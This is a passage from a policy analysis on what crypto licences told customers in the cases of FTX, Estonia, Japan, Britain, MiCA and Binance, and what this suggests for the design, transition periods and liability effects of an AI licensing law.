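In an invented example, 1,000 firms apply for a licence and 200 of them are weak, meaning they are likely to lose their customers' money. The examiner passes 90 per cent of the sound firms and 50 per cent of the weak ones, but the public believes only 5 per cent of the weak firms pass.

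| | Actual result | What the public expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound firms licensed | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Weak firms licensed | 100 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Weak firms as a share of licensees | 12% | 1.4% |

The licence is informative, because choosing a licensed firm lowers the risk of getting a weak one from 20 per cent to 12. But the public thinks the risk is only 1.4 per cent, almost 11 percentage points too low. A saver who will accept a risk of at most 5 per cent would keep her money in the bank if there were no licensing law. With a law, she opens an account because she thinks the licensed firm is safe enough, and unknowingly takes more than twice the risk she would accept.

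The general rule is

weak-to-sound ratio among licensees = weak-to-sound ratio among applicants × (pass rate of weak firms ÷ pass rate of sound firms)

In the example, the ratio of weak to sound licensees is 0.25 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.14, which is the same as 100 weak firms to 720 sound ones. An examiner can be very strict without improving this ratio. If an examiner rejected 85 per cent of applicants at random, 20 per cent of licensees would still be weak.

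The ratio also depends on who applies. Weak firms may be especially keen to apply, because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. If they made up 40 per cent of applicants, 27 per cent of the firms that the same examiner licensed would be weak. If only 20 per cent of all firms in the industry were weak, customers would be less likely to get a weak firm by choosing at random than by choosing a licensed one.

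### FTX's licences

FTX boasted of being the "most regulated" exchange in the world. *How FTX bought its way to become the 'most regulated' crypto exchange* (Prentice, Berwick and Lang, 2022), a Reuters investigation, uses internal documents to explain how it came to make that claim. FTX had spent about $2 billion on "acquisitions for regulatory purposes", buying firms that already had licences because applying for one could take years and lead to uncomfortable questions. In South Africa, where the authorities had warned the public that FTX was not authorised, it made an agreement with a local exchange and then described its activities as "fully regularised". Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, called FTX the "most licensed crypto exchange globally by far" in IFR's *FTX's regulatory push should yield long-term gains, says Bankman-Fried*.

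The table lists six of the group's companies.

| Company | Permission | What it covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Digital Markets, Bahamas | Registration and licence, approved September 2021 | Exchanging crypto-assets for money or for each other | Suspended 10 November 2022 |
| FTX Japan | Two registrations, as a crypto exchange and a financial instruments firm | Crypto exchange; certain securities and derivatives business | Business suspended 10 November 2022 |
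| FTX EU, Cyprus | Investment-firm authorisation, bought March 2022 | Investment services | Suspended 11 November 2022 |
| FTX Australia | Financial services licence, under FTX's ownership from September 2021 | Derivatives and foreign exchange | Suspended mid-November 2022 |
| FTX Exchange FZE, Dubai | Approval for a trial licence, July 2022 | Preparation only, with no clients | Revoked 10 November 2022 |
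| LedgerX, United States | Three federal derivatives licences, bought 2021 | A futures exchange and related services | Stayed in force; LedgerX was not part of the bankruptcy |

The Bahamian permission came closest to covering FTX's main business. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas's *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2022) lists the two kinds of exchange as its permitted activities. The register, dated two days after the suspension, lists no compliance officer, although whoever held the post may have resigned during the collapse. In his *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas*, Attorney General Pinder (2022) stressed that the Bahamas regulated only one of the group's more than 100 companies, which were spread across dozens of jurisdictions.

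The other permissions were narrower. ASIC (2022), the Australian securities regulator, said it did not regulate the crypto exchange run by FTX Australia's subsidiary. In Dubai, FTX had not yet opened the client-money bank account it needed before it could start, according to VARA's *FTX Exchange FZE* (2022), a notice from the local crypto regulator. A person familiar with the US Securities and Exchange Commission's thinking told Reuters that such claims to be licensed were "nominally true" but did not cover what crypto firms actually did.

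If a firm can buy a licence without a new examination, the licence is evidence about the previous owner. FTX got its Cypriot licence by buying K-DNA, a small investment firm. ForkLog reports that FTX claimed the licence let it serve the whole European Economic Area. The Malta Financial Services Authority's *Suspension of Authorisation of FTX EU Ltd* (2022) says that the Cypriot regulator suspended the licence, citing doubts about the suitability of the managers and the protection of client assets, both of which an examiner would normally check before licensing a new applicant. *How did EU regulators miss the FTX horror story?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, argues that the purchase of K-DNA gave European regulators a chance to stop FTX. The head of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, by contrast, said that his agency had lacked the legal power to block the purchase of LedgerX.

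Despite all these permissions, Breydo's *Contagion. FTX, A Sector's Crisis & Crypto's Silent Victims* describes platforms of this kind as "almost entirely unsupervised". Its main subject is the fragmented American system, but supervision was also fragmented internationally. Six regulators looked like more protection to a customer than one, but each examined only one company, and none was responsible for checking whether the group as a whole still had its customers' money. The group did not have it, because FTX had used about $10 billion of deposits to support Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research.

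### Estonia's mass licensing

Estonia is a better test of what happens when an authority examines applicants lightly, because it licensed so many firms. It introduced crypto licences in late 2017, and its financial intelligence unit, which fights money laundering, issued well over a thousand within about three years. An application cost €345, and applicants needed no real business in the country. Firms that served customers elsewhere could advertise a licence from an EU member state.

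In 2020 the government tightened the law and the unit revoked more than a thousand licences. A stricter law in March 2022 required firms to hold more capital and have genuine links to Estonia. By May 2023 nearly 200 more firms had given up their licences and the unit had revoked another 189, which left 100 licensed firms. Some applications contained business plans copied from other firms, and some named directors who did not know they had been appointed.

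These numbers do not show that nine out of ten early licensees were dangerous. Many were probably shell companies that never had a customer, and some sound firms must have left because they could not afford the new capital requirement. But a firm that called itself "licensed in Estonia" in 2019 had passed a far easier examination than one that said the same in 2023, and a customer in Germany or Brazil would have had to follow Estonian legislation to know the difference.

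### The halo effect

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee raised a different worry in *Regulating Crypto* (2023), one that would apply even if examiners made no mistakes. It argued that trading unbacked crypto-assets such as bitcoin is closer to gambling than investing, and should be regulated as gambling. Regulating it as a financial service, the committee said, would create a "halo" that leads consumers to think it safer than it is, or to expect protection that does not exist.

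The government firmly disagreed. It replied that gambling regulation alone would be unlikely to address any of the apparent failures at FTX, which included mixing customers' assets with the firm's own, conflicts of interest and excessive borrowing. The Gambling Commission had no expertise in financial risk. Unusual British rules might also push firms offshore, where British customers could still reach them. To limit the halo effect, the government relied on rules for advertising and disclosure.

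The two sides were mostly talking about different risks. Financial regulation can stop an exchange from losing a customer's bitcoin, but not the bitcoin from losing most of its value. The government was right about the firms, and its proposals dealt with the dangers that had ruined FTX's customers. The committee was right that many people would not distinguish between the two risks. Britain also licenses casinos, but people don't generally take a casino's licence to mean that gambling is a sound investment. The committee offered no measurement of how many people a financial licence would mislead, so it is hard to say whether the halo effect would have harmed consumers more than the lack of financial rules.

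The EU's securities authority, ESMA, later warned that a firm's licence can make its unregulated products seem safer than they are. Companies licensed under MiCA may also sell products that no EU law regulates, often on the same website. In *Avoiding Misperceptions* (2025), ESMA explained that customers of these products are not protected by MiCA's rules on safeguarding assets, conflicts of interest and complaints, and that no national authority supervises the service. It warned that some firms might even use their licence to promote such products.

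ESMA told firms to put regulated and unregulated services in separate sections of their websites, and to state the status of each product at every stage of the sale, not just in the terms and conditions. Before a customer can use an unregulated service, a pop-up window should explain its status and require the customer to tick a box. ESMA also advised firms against mentioning their licence in material about unregulated activities, and against letting unlicensed companies sell through their interfaces. These last two measures are probably more useful than the pop-up, since most people tick boxes without reading the text.

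### Honest trading on licensed exchanges

The best statistical evidence in favour of licensing comes from *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021). In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, which makes the exchange look busier than it is. Exchanges had a strong motive to fake trades because popular websites ranked them by volume. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange whose reported volume was 70 per cent fake moved up 46 places in the rankings.

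"Crypto Wash Trading" examines about 448 million trades in four major crypto-assets on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a BitLicense. The paper classes the other 26 as unregulated and uses web traffic to divide them into ten well-known exchanges and 16 obscure ones.

Cong and colleagues ran three tests on trade sizes. The first used Benford's law, which predicts that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, 30.1 per cent will begin with 1 and 4.6 per cent with 9. On one licensed exchange, 32.75 per cent of bitcoin trade sizes began with 1, close to the prediction. The second test looked for clusters at round sizes, because people like to buy half a bitcoin or a whole one, while automated wash trades tend to have long strings of decimals. The third checked whether very large trades became rarer with size at the rate typical of other financial markets.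 The licensed exchanges showed none of the abnormal patterns. The well-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20 per cent of the tests, and the obscure ones more than 60 per cent.

The method for estimating fake trading assumes that the licensed exchanges had a normal mix of round and unrounded trades. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensed exchange has $3 of unrounded trading for every $1 of round trading. If another exchange reports $100 million of round trading and $900 million of unrounded, the method treats $300 million of the unrounded trading as genuine and the other $600 million as fake. Wash trades averaged 77.5 per cent of volume across the unregulated exchanges, with averages of 53.4 per cent on the well-known ones and 81.8 per cent on the obscure ones.

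The method cannot find much fake trading on the licensed exchanges, because it uses them as its benchmark for honest trading. However, the three tests don't depend on that assumption, and the licensed exchanges passed those too. A bigger limitation is that there were only three licensed exchanges, all at least five years old, and they may have been honest before they applied for licences. Coinbase, a BitLicense holder, did pay a fine, though, for wash trading that had taken place some years earlier. Accurate volume figures also don't show that an exchange keeps its customers' coins safe.

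The record of other exchanges with licensed subsidiaries helps to explain FTX. Huobi and OKEx had subsidiaries with Japanese licences, but their main exchanges did not have a BitLicense. These two and Binance, which Cong and colleagues describe as registered in Britain after the sample period, each failed only one or two tests. But by the same estimate, more than half of the three exchanges' volume was fake on average. A licensed subsidiary suggested a somewhat better group, but did little to guarantee that the group's main exchange behaved well.

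### Low approval rates in Britain

Britain's FCA turned away far more firms than Estonia did. By January 2023, according to its own figures, it had dealt with 265 applications for registration. It had approved 41, or 15 per cent, and rejected 29 as inadequate submissions. The other 195 were refused or withdrawn. In the year to March 2024, more than 87 per cent of applications were refused, rejected or withdrawn.

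A low approval rate suggests that the examination was serious, but not that it was accurate. Suppose half of all applicants are weak. An examiner who passes 27 per cent of the sound firms and 3 per cent of the weak ones approves 15 per cent overall, and a tenth of the approved firms are weak. An examiner who passes 15 per cent of each group has the same approval rate, but half of the approved firms are weak. The FCA's figures fit either case. Telling them apart would require following the registered firms for several years and comparing them with the firms that failed to register and carried on elsewhere.

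The FCA was checking firms' controls on money laundering, so customers could learn little from the result about the safety of their coins. Firms that are careful about one probably tend to be careful about the other, but the link may not be strong.

### FTX's customers in Japan

FTX entered Japan by buying Liquid Group (Blockworks, *FTX Acquires Liquid Group, Expanding Presence in Japan*), so it owned a business already subject to Japan's custody rules. After FTX began to collapse, the local company insisted it was "a separate entity that strictly follows the Japanese regulation on asset segregation" (Cryptonewz, 2022). Bankman-Fried had made similar promises about the whole group, so customers had little reason to believe this one.

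Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep assets in the country (*Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc*, 2022). The regulator told the company to hold assets in Japan equal to its liabilities, so that they could not flow to FTX companies abroad, according to The Block's *FTX Japan ordered by country's financial regulator to suspend operations*.

FTX Japan's customers began to withdraw their coins in February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed. Customers of FTX's main exchange waited until 2025 for their first repayments, and the bankruptcy court valued their claims at November 2022 prices, before bitcoin rose several-fold.

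Both groups of customers had trusted the same owner and held accounts with a licensed company. They fared differently because the two licences had different day-to-day requirements. In Japan the coins were still there when the parent company failed, so an order to keep them in the country was enough. The Bahamian commission also acted quickly, freezing FTX's local assets eight days after the first press report of trouble at Alameda, but by then most of the money was gone.

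### Choosing good firms or changing them

A licence could protect customers by keeping weak firms out or by making licensed firms behave better. Crypto regulators have a poor record of choosing firms. The Bahamas approved FTX, Cyprus let it take over a licensed firm, and Estonia had to revoke most of the licences it had issued. In Cong and colleagues' study, licensed exchanges look more honest than the rest, but the study cannot separate the effect of choosing honest firms from that of supervising them.

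The evidence that licensing changes firms is better, though it rests heavily on Japan. The Japanese authorities did not have to judge FTX's character correctly, because segregating customer assets works even under a dishonest owner, provided that somebody checks the coins. Without such rules and checks, a licence is little more than a label, though the label can still be valuable to the firm. When FTX asked investors for hundreds of millions of dollars, it presented its licences as "regulatory moats" and a key competitive advantage. Duke University's Lee Reiners describes the arrangement in the Bahamas as "mutual legitimacy", in which the regulator also gained prestige from its famous licensee.

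This suggests that an AI licence should depend less on whether a developer seems responsible and more on conditions that, like the segregated coins in Japan, limit the damage if the examiner has misjudged it. A licence could require a developer to keep its most dangerous models' weights on isolated machines, have two people approve any copy, and prove every few months that it can shut a model down. An inspector can check all of these directly, though they would not make a model safe.

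### What an AI approval would show

A release approval would show that officials, using the tests available at the time, did not find enough danger to refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 100 new models have a seriously dangerous ability. Tests find six of the ten and raise no false alarms, so the authority approves 94 models, of which four (4.3 per cent) are dangerous. If the public believes that the tests find 99 per cent of dangerous models, it will expect only about 0.1 per cent of approved models to be dangerous. While the tests are immature, nobody knows whether they find 30, 60 or 90 per cent of dangerous models, so the authority could not correct the public's mistake.

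The public could also misunderstand what the approval covers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, addresses catastrophic risk. A model could pose an acceptable level of that risk and still give a teenager dangerous medical advice. If parents and schools took a judgement about catastrophes as a judgement about children's safety, they would be making the mistake ESMA described.

That bill has assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so they might give a favourable opinion of a very useful model even if many people would find its risk alarming. Newspapers would probably call the model safe in their headlines.

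A passed audit would usually show something narrower, such as that a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with a lax framework could pass easily, while one with a demanding framework might fail over a missed deadline. Customers who compared only the results would prefer the lax developer.

A licensed assessor puts another step between the government and the model, and much of the assessor's evidence may come from tests the developer ran. An advertisement could still truthfully mention a "government-licensed" assessor, and many readers would take this to mean the government had checked the model.

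### Who would rely on it

A hospital that buys access to a model can test whether it summarises medical notes correctly, but not whether somebody could steal its weights or use it to plan an attack. For those risks, the hospital would have to rely on a government approval. Its managers might also skip some of their own checks, assuming that the government had already done the difficult testing. If many buyers did this, approvals could reduce the total amount of testing.

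Investors have more money for checks than customers do, but FTX fooled them too. Verdict, a business news site, notes that FTX gained credibility from backers such as Sequoia Capital and BlackRock. These famous investors could reassure customers, but the investors had themselves been shown the licences. Several endorsements that looked independent may have come partly from the same few examinations. An approved AI model could similarly attract insurers, cloud companies and foreign buyers who all rely on one test report.

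Governments would rely on approvals as well. A country with no testers of its own might accept an American approval, as EU states accept each other's crypto licences. The authority that granted the approval would have a reason to play down later evidence of danger, since withdrawing it would suggest the authority had made a mistake. Pinder's address is a mild example. Seventeen days after the Bahamas suspended FTX, he described the country's crypto law as among the world's leading frameworks and cited the fast suspension as proof. An AI authority could reduce this temptation by having models reviewed after release by officials who didn't approve them.

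### Licences as liability shields

If someone sues over harm that an approved model caused, a court may have to decide what the approval proves. American courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence that a company was careful, but not as a complete defence. Legislatures can give approval more legal weight. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by state-approved private bodies a defence against some injury and property claims. The bill stalled in committee.

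There is a fair argument for some protection. A developer that has shown officials everything and done what they asked may reasonably object if a jury that sees only the accident later decides the developer should have done more. Protection could also persuade companies to accept an examination the law does not require. But if a licence is compulsory, developers don't need a reward for applying.

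A full shield from liability would also remove a reason for developers to take precautions that the examiner has not thought of. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, preventing $50 million of expected harm. A developer that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to buy the safeguard, but a shielded developer has none unless its licence requires it. An authority that knows less about the technology than the company does will miss many such precautions.

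American law on medical devices shows one way to draw the line. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter blocked state-law claims over its safety. The Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours on each review of that type. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that went through a much lighter review, which took about 20 hours. The court based both decisions on the wording of the statute, but the result also makes sense as policy, because a company got more protection where officials had examined the product more thoroughly.

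By that standard, approvals based on today's AI tests should give developers little protection from liability. A court could presume that a developer was careful, but only about the risks the authority examined. The victim could rebut that presumption by showing that the developer hid a test result or ignored a later warning. Crypto law offers no precedent for broader protection, since a firm licensed under MiCA must still compensate clients for lost assets if the loss is attributable to it.

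### If nobody issues a licence

Supporters of licensing reasonably reply that if governments refuse to license an activity because people might trust the licence too much, the public will have no official signal and will rely on something else. Before regulators covered most of the market, crypto customers chose exchanges partly by reported trading volume, and Cong and colleagues showed how easily exchanges could fake it. Verdict complained that over 95 per cent of crypto transactions took place on exchanges outside the US, so customers depended on foreign rules they knew nothing about.

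AI customers are in a similar position. They have scores on public tests, the companies' reputations, and safety reports whose contents the developers largely decide themselves. In the first example, customers who understood the licence correctly would be better off with it, because a 12 per cent risk is lower than a 20 per cent risk. False comfort is therefore a reason to try explaining a licence better before abolishing it.

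But the reply doesn't show that the signal has to be a simple yes or no. An authority that approves a model could publish which version it examined, on what date, for which risks, and how confident the testers were. It could also bar developers from advertising the approval without naming those limits, and from mentioning it in material about other products, as ESMA did for crypto firms. This would seriously restrict a developer that wants to call its model "government approved".

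Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to people who want to build one. The authority could still publish that it had tested for this risk and required changes before release, or that it had not tested for it.

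## Existing firms: transition periods and barriers to entry

A new licensing law may let firms that are already trading keep operating while they apply, which gives them a temporary advantage over firms still preparing to open. Existing firms may also gain a lasting advantage, because the cost of getting and keeping a licence discourages newcomers for as long as the law is in force.

### What waiting costs a newcomer

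Suppose, with invented figures, that two exchanges each spend $200,000 on an application and $50,000 a month on staff and offices, and that the authority takes 12 months to decide. The existing exchange may keep trading and earns $80,000 a month from its customers, so it ends the year $160,000 ahead. The newcomer has to wait, and has spent $800,000 before it makes its first sale. The difference between them is $960,000, which follows from a simple rule:

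advantage of the existing firm = months of waiting × monthly revenue

The rule leaves out the cost of applying because the existing firm and the new entrant both pay it. A government that wants to reduce the existing firm's advantage should therefore decide applications faster, since lowering the application fee would not reduce it.

Fixed compliance costs put small firms at a disadvantage. If the rules cost every exchange $300,000 a year, an exchange with one million customers pays 30 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 customers pays $30. This disadvantage continues after both firms have licences, and a newcomer can only escape it by growing.

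### Transitions without a firm end date

New York treated a firm that applied within 45 days as complying with the licence requirement until the superintendent refused its application. The rule set no limit on how long this could last. Bittrex, a Seattle exchange, applied in August 2015 and served New Yorkers until April 2019, when the state's Department of Financial Services rejected its application. The department criticised its anti-money-laundering controls and found accounts under names such as "Donald Duck". Bittrex disputed the findings, but had to stop serving New Yorkers and was given 60 days to wind down.

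In 2022 two US Treasury agencies penalised Bittrex for failures that included more than 116,000 transactions with users in sanctioned places, such as Iran and Crimea, between 2014 and 2017. Part of this period fell within the 44 months when New York let the firm trade while the state considered its licence application. New York eventually reached a defensible decision, but that decision protected nobody while the application was pending.

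Japan gave existing exchanges six months from April 2017 to apply for registration, and those that applied could keep operating until the Financial Services Agency decided. These exchanges, legally known as "deemed" operators, had the same duties as registered ones, but the agency had not yet checked whether they could perform them.

Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange, was one of these deemed operators and advertised on national television while its application was pending. On 26 January 2018, hackers stole coins worth about 58 billion yen (some $530 million) from about 260,000 customers. Coincheck had kept the coins in a wallet connected to the internet. It repaid the customers about 46 billion yen from its own money and obtained registration in January 2019 under a new owner. After the theft, the agency inspected the other deemed operators, and most of them withdrew their applications within months.

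Registration would not necessarily have protected Coincheck's customers, since Zaif, an exchange the agency had already registered, lost about 7 billion yen to hackers in September 2018. But the transition rule did let Coincheck take on a very large number of customers before anyone had examined how it stored their coins. In December 2018, an expert group convened by the agency recommended that firms in any future transition not take on new customers or add new products. Such a restriction would have limited the damage at Coincheck without forcing existing customers out.

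Britain set a deadline for existing firms but repeatedly extended it. Businesses already trading on 10 January 2020 had a year to register with the FCA. The FCA could not process the applications in time, so it created a temporary register, due to close in July 2021. It then extended the register to March 2022 and let about a dozen firms stay on it after that. Businesses that started after 10 January 2020 had to wait for full registration before they could trade. A new firm could therefore be kept from trading while an existing firm with worse controls traded for two years.

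| Regime | Who could continue | Time limit | Effect of a pending application |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | Firms that applied within 45 days | None | Firm could trade until refused |
| Japan, 2017 | Firms that applied within six months | None | Firm could trade until the agency decided |
| Britain, 2020 | Firms trading before 10 January 2020 that applied by mid-December | January 2021, later July 2021, later March 2022, with exceptions | Firm could trade under temporary registration |
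| European Union, 2024 | Firms trading lawfully before 30 December 2024 | 1 July 2026 at the latest | No protection after the time limit |

### MiCA's limited transition

Article 143(3) of MiCA let existing firms continue operating until 1 July 2026 or until an authority decided on their application, whichever came sooner. A member state could shorten or skip this period if it considered its earlier rules less strict than MiCA.

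Many states' earlier rules were much less strict. The European Commission confirmed in ESMA's *Grandfathering clause and applicable AML laws* (2024) that a firm could use the transition even if it had registered only under anti-money-laundering rules. A firm founded after MiCA entered into force also qualified if it was trading lawfully before the end of 2024, according to ESMA's *New CASPs established before (and after) 30 December 2024* (2024). A founder could therefore open under a light national regime in late 2024 and delay complying with MiCA for up to 18 months.

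ESMA saw this risk early and asked member states to allow no more than 12 months, according to *MiCA* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Many ignored the request. A later edition of ESMA's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States under Article 143* (2024) shows 12 states with the full 18 months, six states with 12 months, Sweden with nine months and six states with six months. Belgium and Portugal had not announced a period, and some of the listed periods were not yet part of national law. Spain moved to a longer period as late as December 2025. *MiCA cliff edge risk in Spain mitigated as ESMA updates list* (Lakeman, Arizón and Pizeta, 2025) describes this change as part of a trend among member states to adjust their periods.

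The different transition lengths caused trouble for firms with customers in several countries. ESMA (2024) gave the example of a firm that applies in a country with a 12-month transition but also serves customers in a country with a six-month one. If its licence arrives at the end of the 12 months, it can go up to six months without the right to serve customers in the second country. Firms could not passport their old national registrations, so they had no simple way to fill the gap.

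Several states also required firms to apply well before the transition ended. The cut-off was 30 December 2024 in Denmark, 31 July 2025 in Czechia, 30 December 2025 in Italy and 27 February 2026 in Cyprus. Cypriot firms that missed the date had to submit a wind-down plan, according to Mondaq. An early cut-off gives the authority time to examine each firm properly. It also identifies the firms that do not intend to apply, so the authority can start moving their customers elsewhere.

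### The deadline of 1 July 2026

The EU deadline held, probably because it was written into the regulation and extending it would have required amending the law. ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026), issued in April, warned that any firm still serving EU clients without a licence after 1 July would be in breach of EU law. This included firms with pending applications. BTC-ECHO's *EU zieht den Stecker* (2026) reports that Bitget, a large exchange, had applied in Austria but reached the deadline without an announced approval.

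Relatively few firms were ready. Lambert (2026), in *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers*, cites an estimate by the data firm Kaiko that about 210 of more than 1,200 firms with older registrations (less than 18 per cent) had obtained a MiCA licence by late June. Ten jurisdictions had issued none. The register listed 294 firms in mid-July, according to press counts, and 407 on 18 November, according to iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto*.

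Kaiko's figure overstates the exit. A company that operated across Europe often held several national registrations but needed only one MiCA licence. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, had registrations in six EU countries, and a successful application would have replaced them with a single licence. Other registered firms probably never had many customers. Measuring how much of the market was left without a licence would require figures for customers or assets rather than a count of firms.

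In June, ESMA (2026) said unlicensed firms had to stop advertising and taking new customers, limit their services to helping customers sell or move their assets, and hold those assets only as long as an orderly exit required. They also had to tell customers repeatedly when any remaining positions would close. ESMA acknowledged that the firms affected might include "significant providers".

### Binance's customers

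Binance applied for a MiCA license in Greece in January 2026, more than a year after the transition began. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance halts EU services after failed MiCA license* (2026), Reuters reported in June that the Greek authority was preparing to refuse the application. Greek, Irish and Latvian officials had raised concerns about money laundering controls and the company's structure. Binance disputed the report and said the authority considered its application compliant, but withdrew the application on 24 June, before any formal decision. The same week, it told customers in France, Italy, Spain and Poland to move their assets.

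Three months later, Binance was still serving some customers in the EU. The Straits Times' *EU questions Binance over continued operations despite wind-down order* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that regulators were questioning Binance's use of reverse solicitation, the exception for customers who approach a foreign firm on their own initiative. Binance said it complied with the rules wherever it operated. ESMA replied that enforcement was up to national authorities, according to Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026). The deadline had ended Binance's national permissions, but a firm with servers and companies abroad could continue until a national authority acted.

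On 30 October hackers took an estimated $6.3 billion from Binance in the largest crypto theft on record. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports that partners helped freeze roughly half of it and that Binance suspended withdrawals and promised to cover all losses. EU customers who had not yet moved their coins also had to wait, but no loss specific to them is known.

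As with Coincheck, a firm without a licence still held customers' coins at the time of the theft. It is less clear that a licence would have prevented the theft, since Binance preliminarily found that the attacker got in through an engineer's laptop, a weakness that an examiner might easily have missed. But a licence would have given customers a stronger claim, since ESMA had warned that customers of unlicensed firms would not have MiCA's protections, such as its liability rule for lost assets.

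Leaving could also be expensive for customers who did not act in time. The Paypers' *Binance to close EU accounts as MiCA transition ends* (2026) reports that Binance planned to close their accounts on 31 December and charge a monthly fee from 29 November. The fee is 0.025 per cent of the remaining crypto or 10 USDC (about $10 in stablecoins), whichever is higher, so anyone with less than about $40,000 would pay the minimum. The two planned charges would take a fifth of a $100 balance, and the first would take all of an $8 balance. These terms come from emails that users posted online, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

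A transition law could avoid much of this by making firms pay for their own exit. It could ban closing fees for a year and require firms to transfer unclaimed assets to a licensed custodian, because small customers are the most likely to miss an email and have the least reason to hire a lawyer.

### Application costs, delays and new entrants

Official fees for crypto licences are low. Britain initially charged £2,000 or £10,000 for registration, depending on the firm's income from crypto. MiCA requires minimum capital of €50,000, €125,000 or €150,000, depending on the service, which is not much for a serious exchange. The larger burdens are lawyers, compliance staff and time.

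Official time limits are short. An EU authority has 25 working days to check that an application is complete before its decision period starts. Including the pause that MiCA allows, the two stages take about four months if the application needs no corrections. Firms have often waited much longer. Coinbase applied for its BitLicense in 2015 and got it in January 2017. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that a shortage of crypto expertise had slowed the FCA's registrations. New firms therefore have to plan for delays caused by staff shortages at the regulator.

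There is little direct evidence on how much this reduces entry in crypto. The best comparison is with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which also imposed costs that were not proportional to a firm's size. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or have handled personal data carelessly.

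MiCA has not closed the market to new licensees. The register gained more than 100 firms between mid-July and mid-November, though many of them are not start-ups. Germany has 128 of the 407 licensed providers, and iProUP attributes its lead to banks such as Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank and to credit cooperatives. A bank already has compliance staff and a lighter route into the market, so the rules that deter a small exchange may help a bank enter. Whether trading becomes more concentrated depends on where Binance's former customers go, which is hard to infer from the number of licensees.

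For frontier AI, waiting for a licence would probably matter more than the paperwork. Suppose a new developer has leased a cluster for $2 billion a year and needs a licence before it can train. A six-month wait would cost it $1 billion. An existing developer could use its cluster for other work or keep earning from older models while it waited. A law could reduce this difference by letting newcomers apply before they have a cluster and giving them a provisional answer that investors could rely on.

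### What an AI law could exempt

An AI licensing law would also have to deal with training runs already under way and with existing models, including those that developers offer to customers, those whose weights anyone can download, and those that companies use only internally. A transition rule that suits one of these may be useless for another.

A model that runs on its developer's servers most closely resembles a crypto exchange. The authority could let the developer keep offering the model temporarily, then order the developer to stop if it failed the examination. Businesses that had built software on the model would need notice, but they could usually switch to another model.

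An 18-month grace period would not affect copies of published weights already in circulation. The law could still require the original developer to report what it knows about the model's dangers, and require a license from companies that host the model for many users. Requiring permission for the next version would be far more useful.

Outsiders may not know that a developer's internal models exist, so after the law took effect, a developer could claim that a new model had already been in use for months. To prevent this, the authority could ask for a confidential list of models on the starting date and treat any model missing from the list as new.

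The harm from interrupting training runs already under way is probably the easiest for lobbyists to exaggerate. A developer can save its progress and resume later without losing the work, but an idle cluster may cost millions of dollars a day. The authority could let the run continue if the developer immediately met basic conditions for protecting the weights, and then require a licence before it releases the model or uses it internally.

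The EU AI Act already gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, while developers of newer models have had duties from the start. Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules for them take effect stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A company may therefore prefer to keep an outdated system rather than change it and have to comply.

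MiCA's transition period was open to firms that started operating after the law was adopted. A similar rule in an AI law would encourage developers to start large training runs or release models early to qualify. Lawmakers could avoid this rush by exempting only models that existed when they published the bill. This would only deny developers special treatment later, though they would object that it binds them before the law has passed.

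### Eleven leading models in 18 months

An exemption for existing models and an exemption for existing companies would have very different effects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, a period of 28 months. That is about one every seven weeks. At that rate, an 18-month grace period would span

18 × 17 ÷ 28 ≈ 11 changes.

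If the law temporarily exempted existing companies, as MiCA did, developers could release about eleven leading models before the authority had to approve any of them. If the exemption lasted as long as New York's did for Bittrex, they could release about 27. But if the law exempted only models already on the market, the next leading model would need approval, and it would probably be released within two months.

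The count is an imperfect measure of danger. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, and much of the change may come from a few companies overtaking one another. No one knows whether the pace will continue, but even at half the rate, an 18-month company-wide exemption would cover five or six new leaders. Crypto firms changed their products too, but the main risk, that an exchange would lose the coins it held, stayed much the same throughout the transition. With AI, the most serious risks during a transition may come from models that did not exist when the transition began.

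### A pause until the rules exist

A government could instead forbid new training and releases until it has a working licensing system, as Sanders and Casar's bill would. Nobody could then use a transition period to release dangerous models. A pause would also make developers want the licensing authority to hire staff and write its rules quickly, whereas under New York's rule, a firm with a weak application gained from every month of delay.

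A pause would not treat existing firms and newcomers equally. A developer with a popular public model could apparently continue to sell it, while a newcomer could not train a rival. The pause might also protect the existing developer from its strongest competitors, who could not release anything better either. If the licensing authority took three years to start work, newcomers might run out of money first. The public would also go without useful new models.

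Legislators could combine parts of both designs by letting developers keep offering their existing models but requiring permission for more capable ones from the first day. This resembles the Japanese expert group's advice to let deemed operators serve existing customers without expanding. The authority would have to be ready to take applications and have a deadline for deciding them, and developers would have to be allowed to repair faults in their existing models. Until the authority is ready, legislators still have to choose between letting developers release new models unexamined and holding them all back. The case for holding them back is stronger if one bad release could be catastrophic and irreversible, and much weaker if officials can detect a dangerous model and shut it down in time.

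### FTX and the Senate commodities bill

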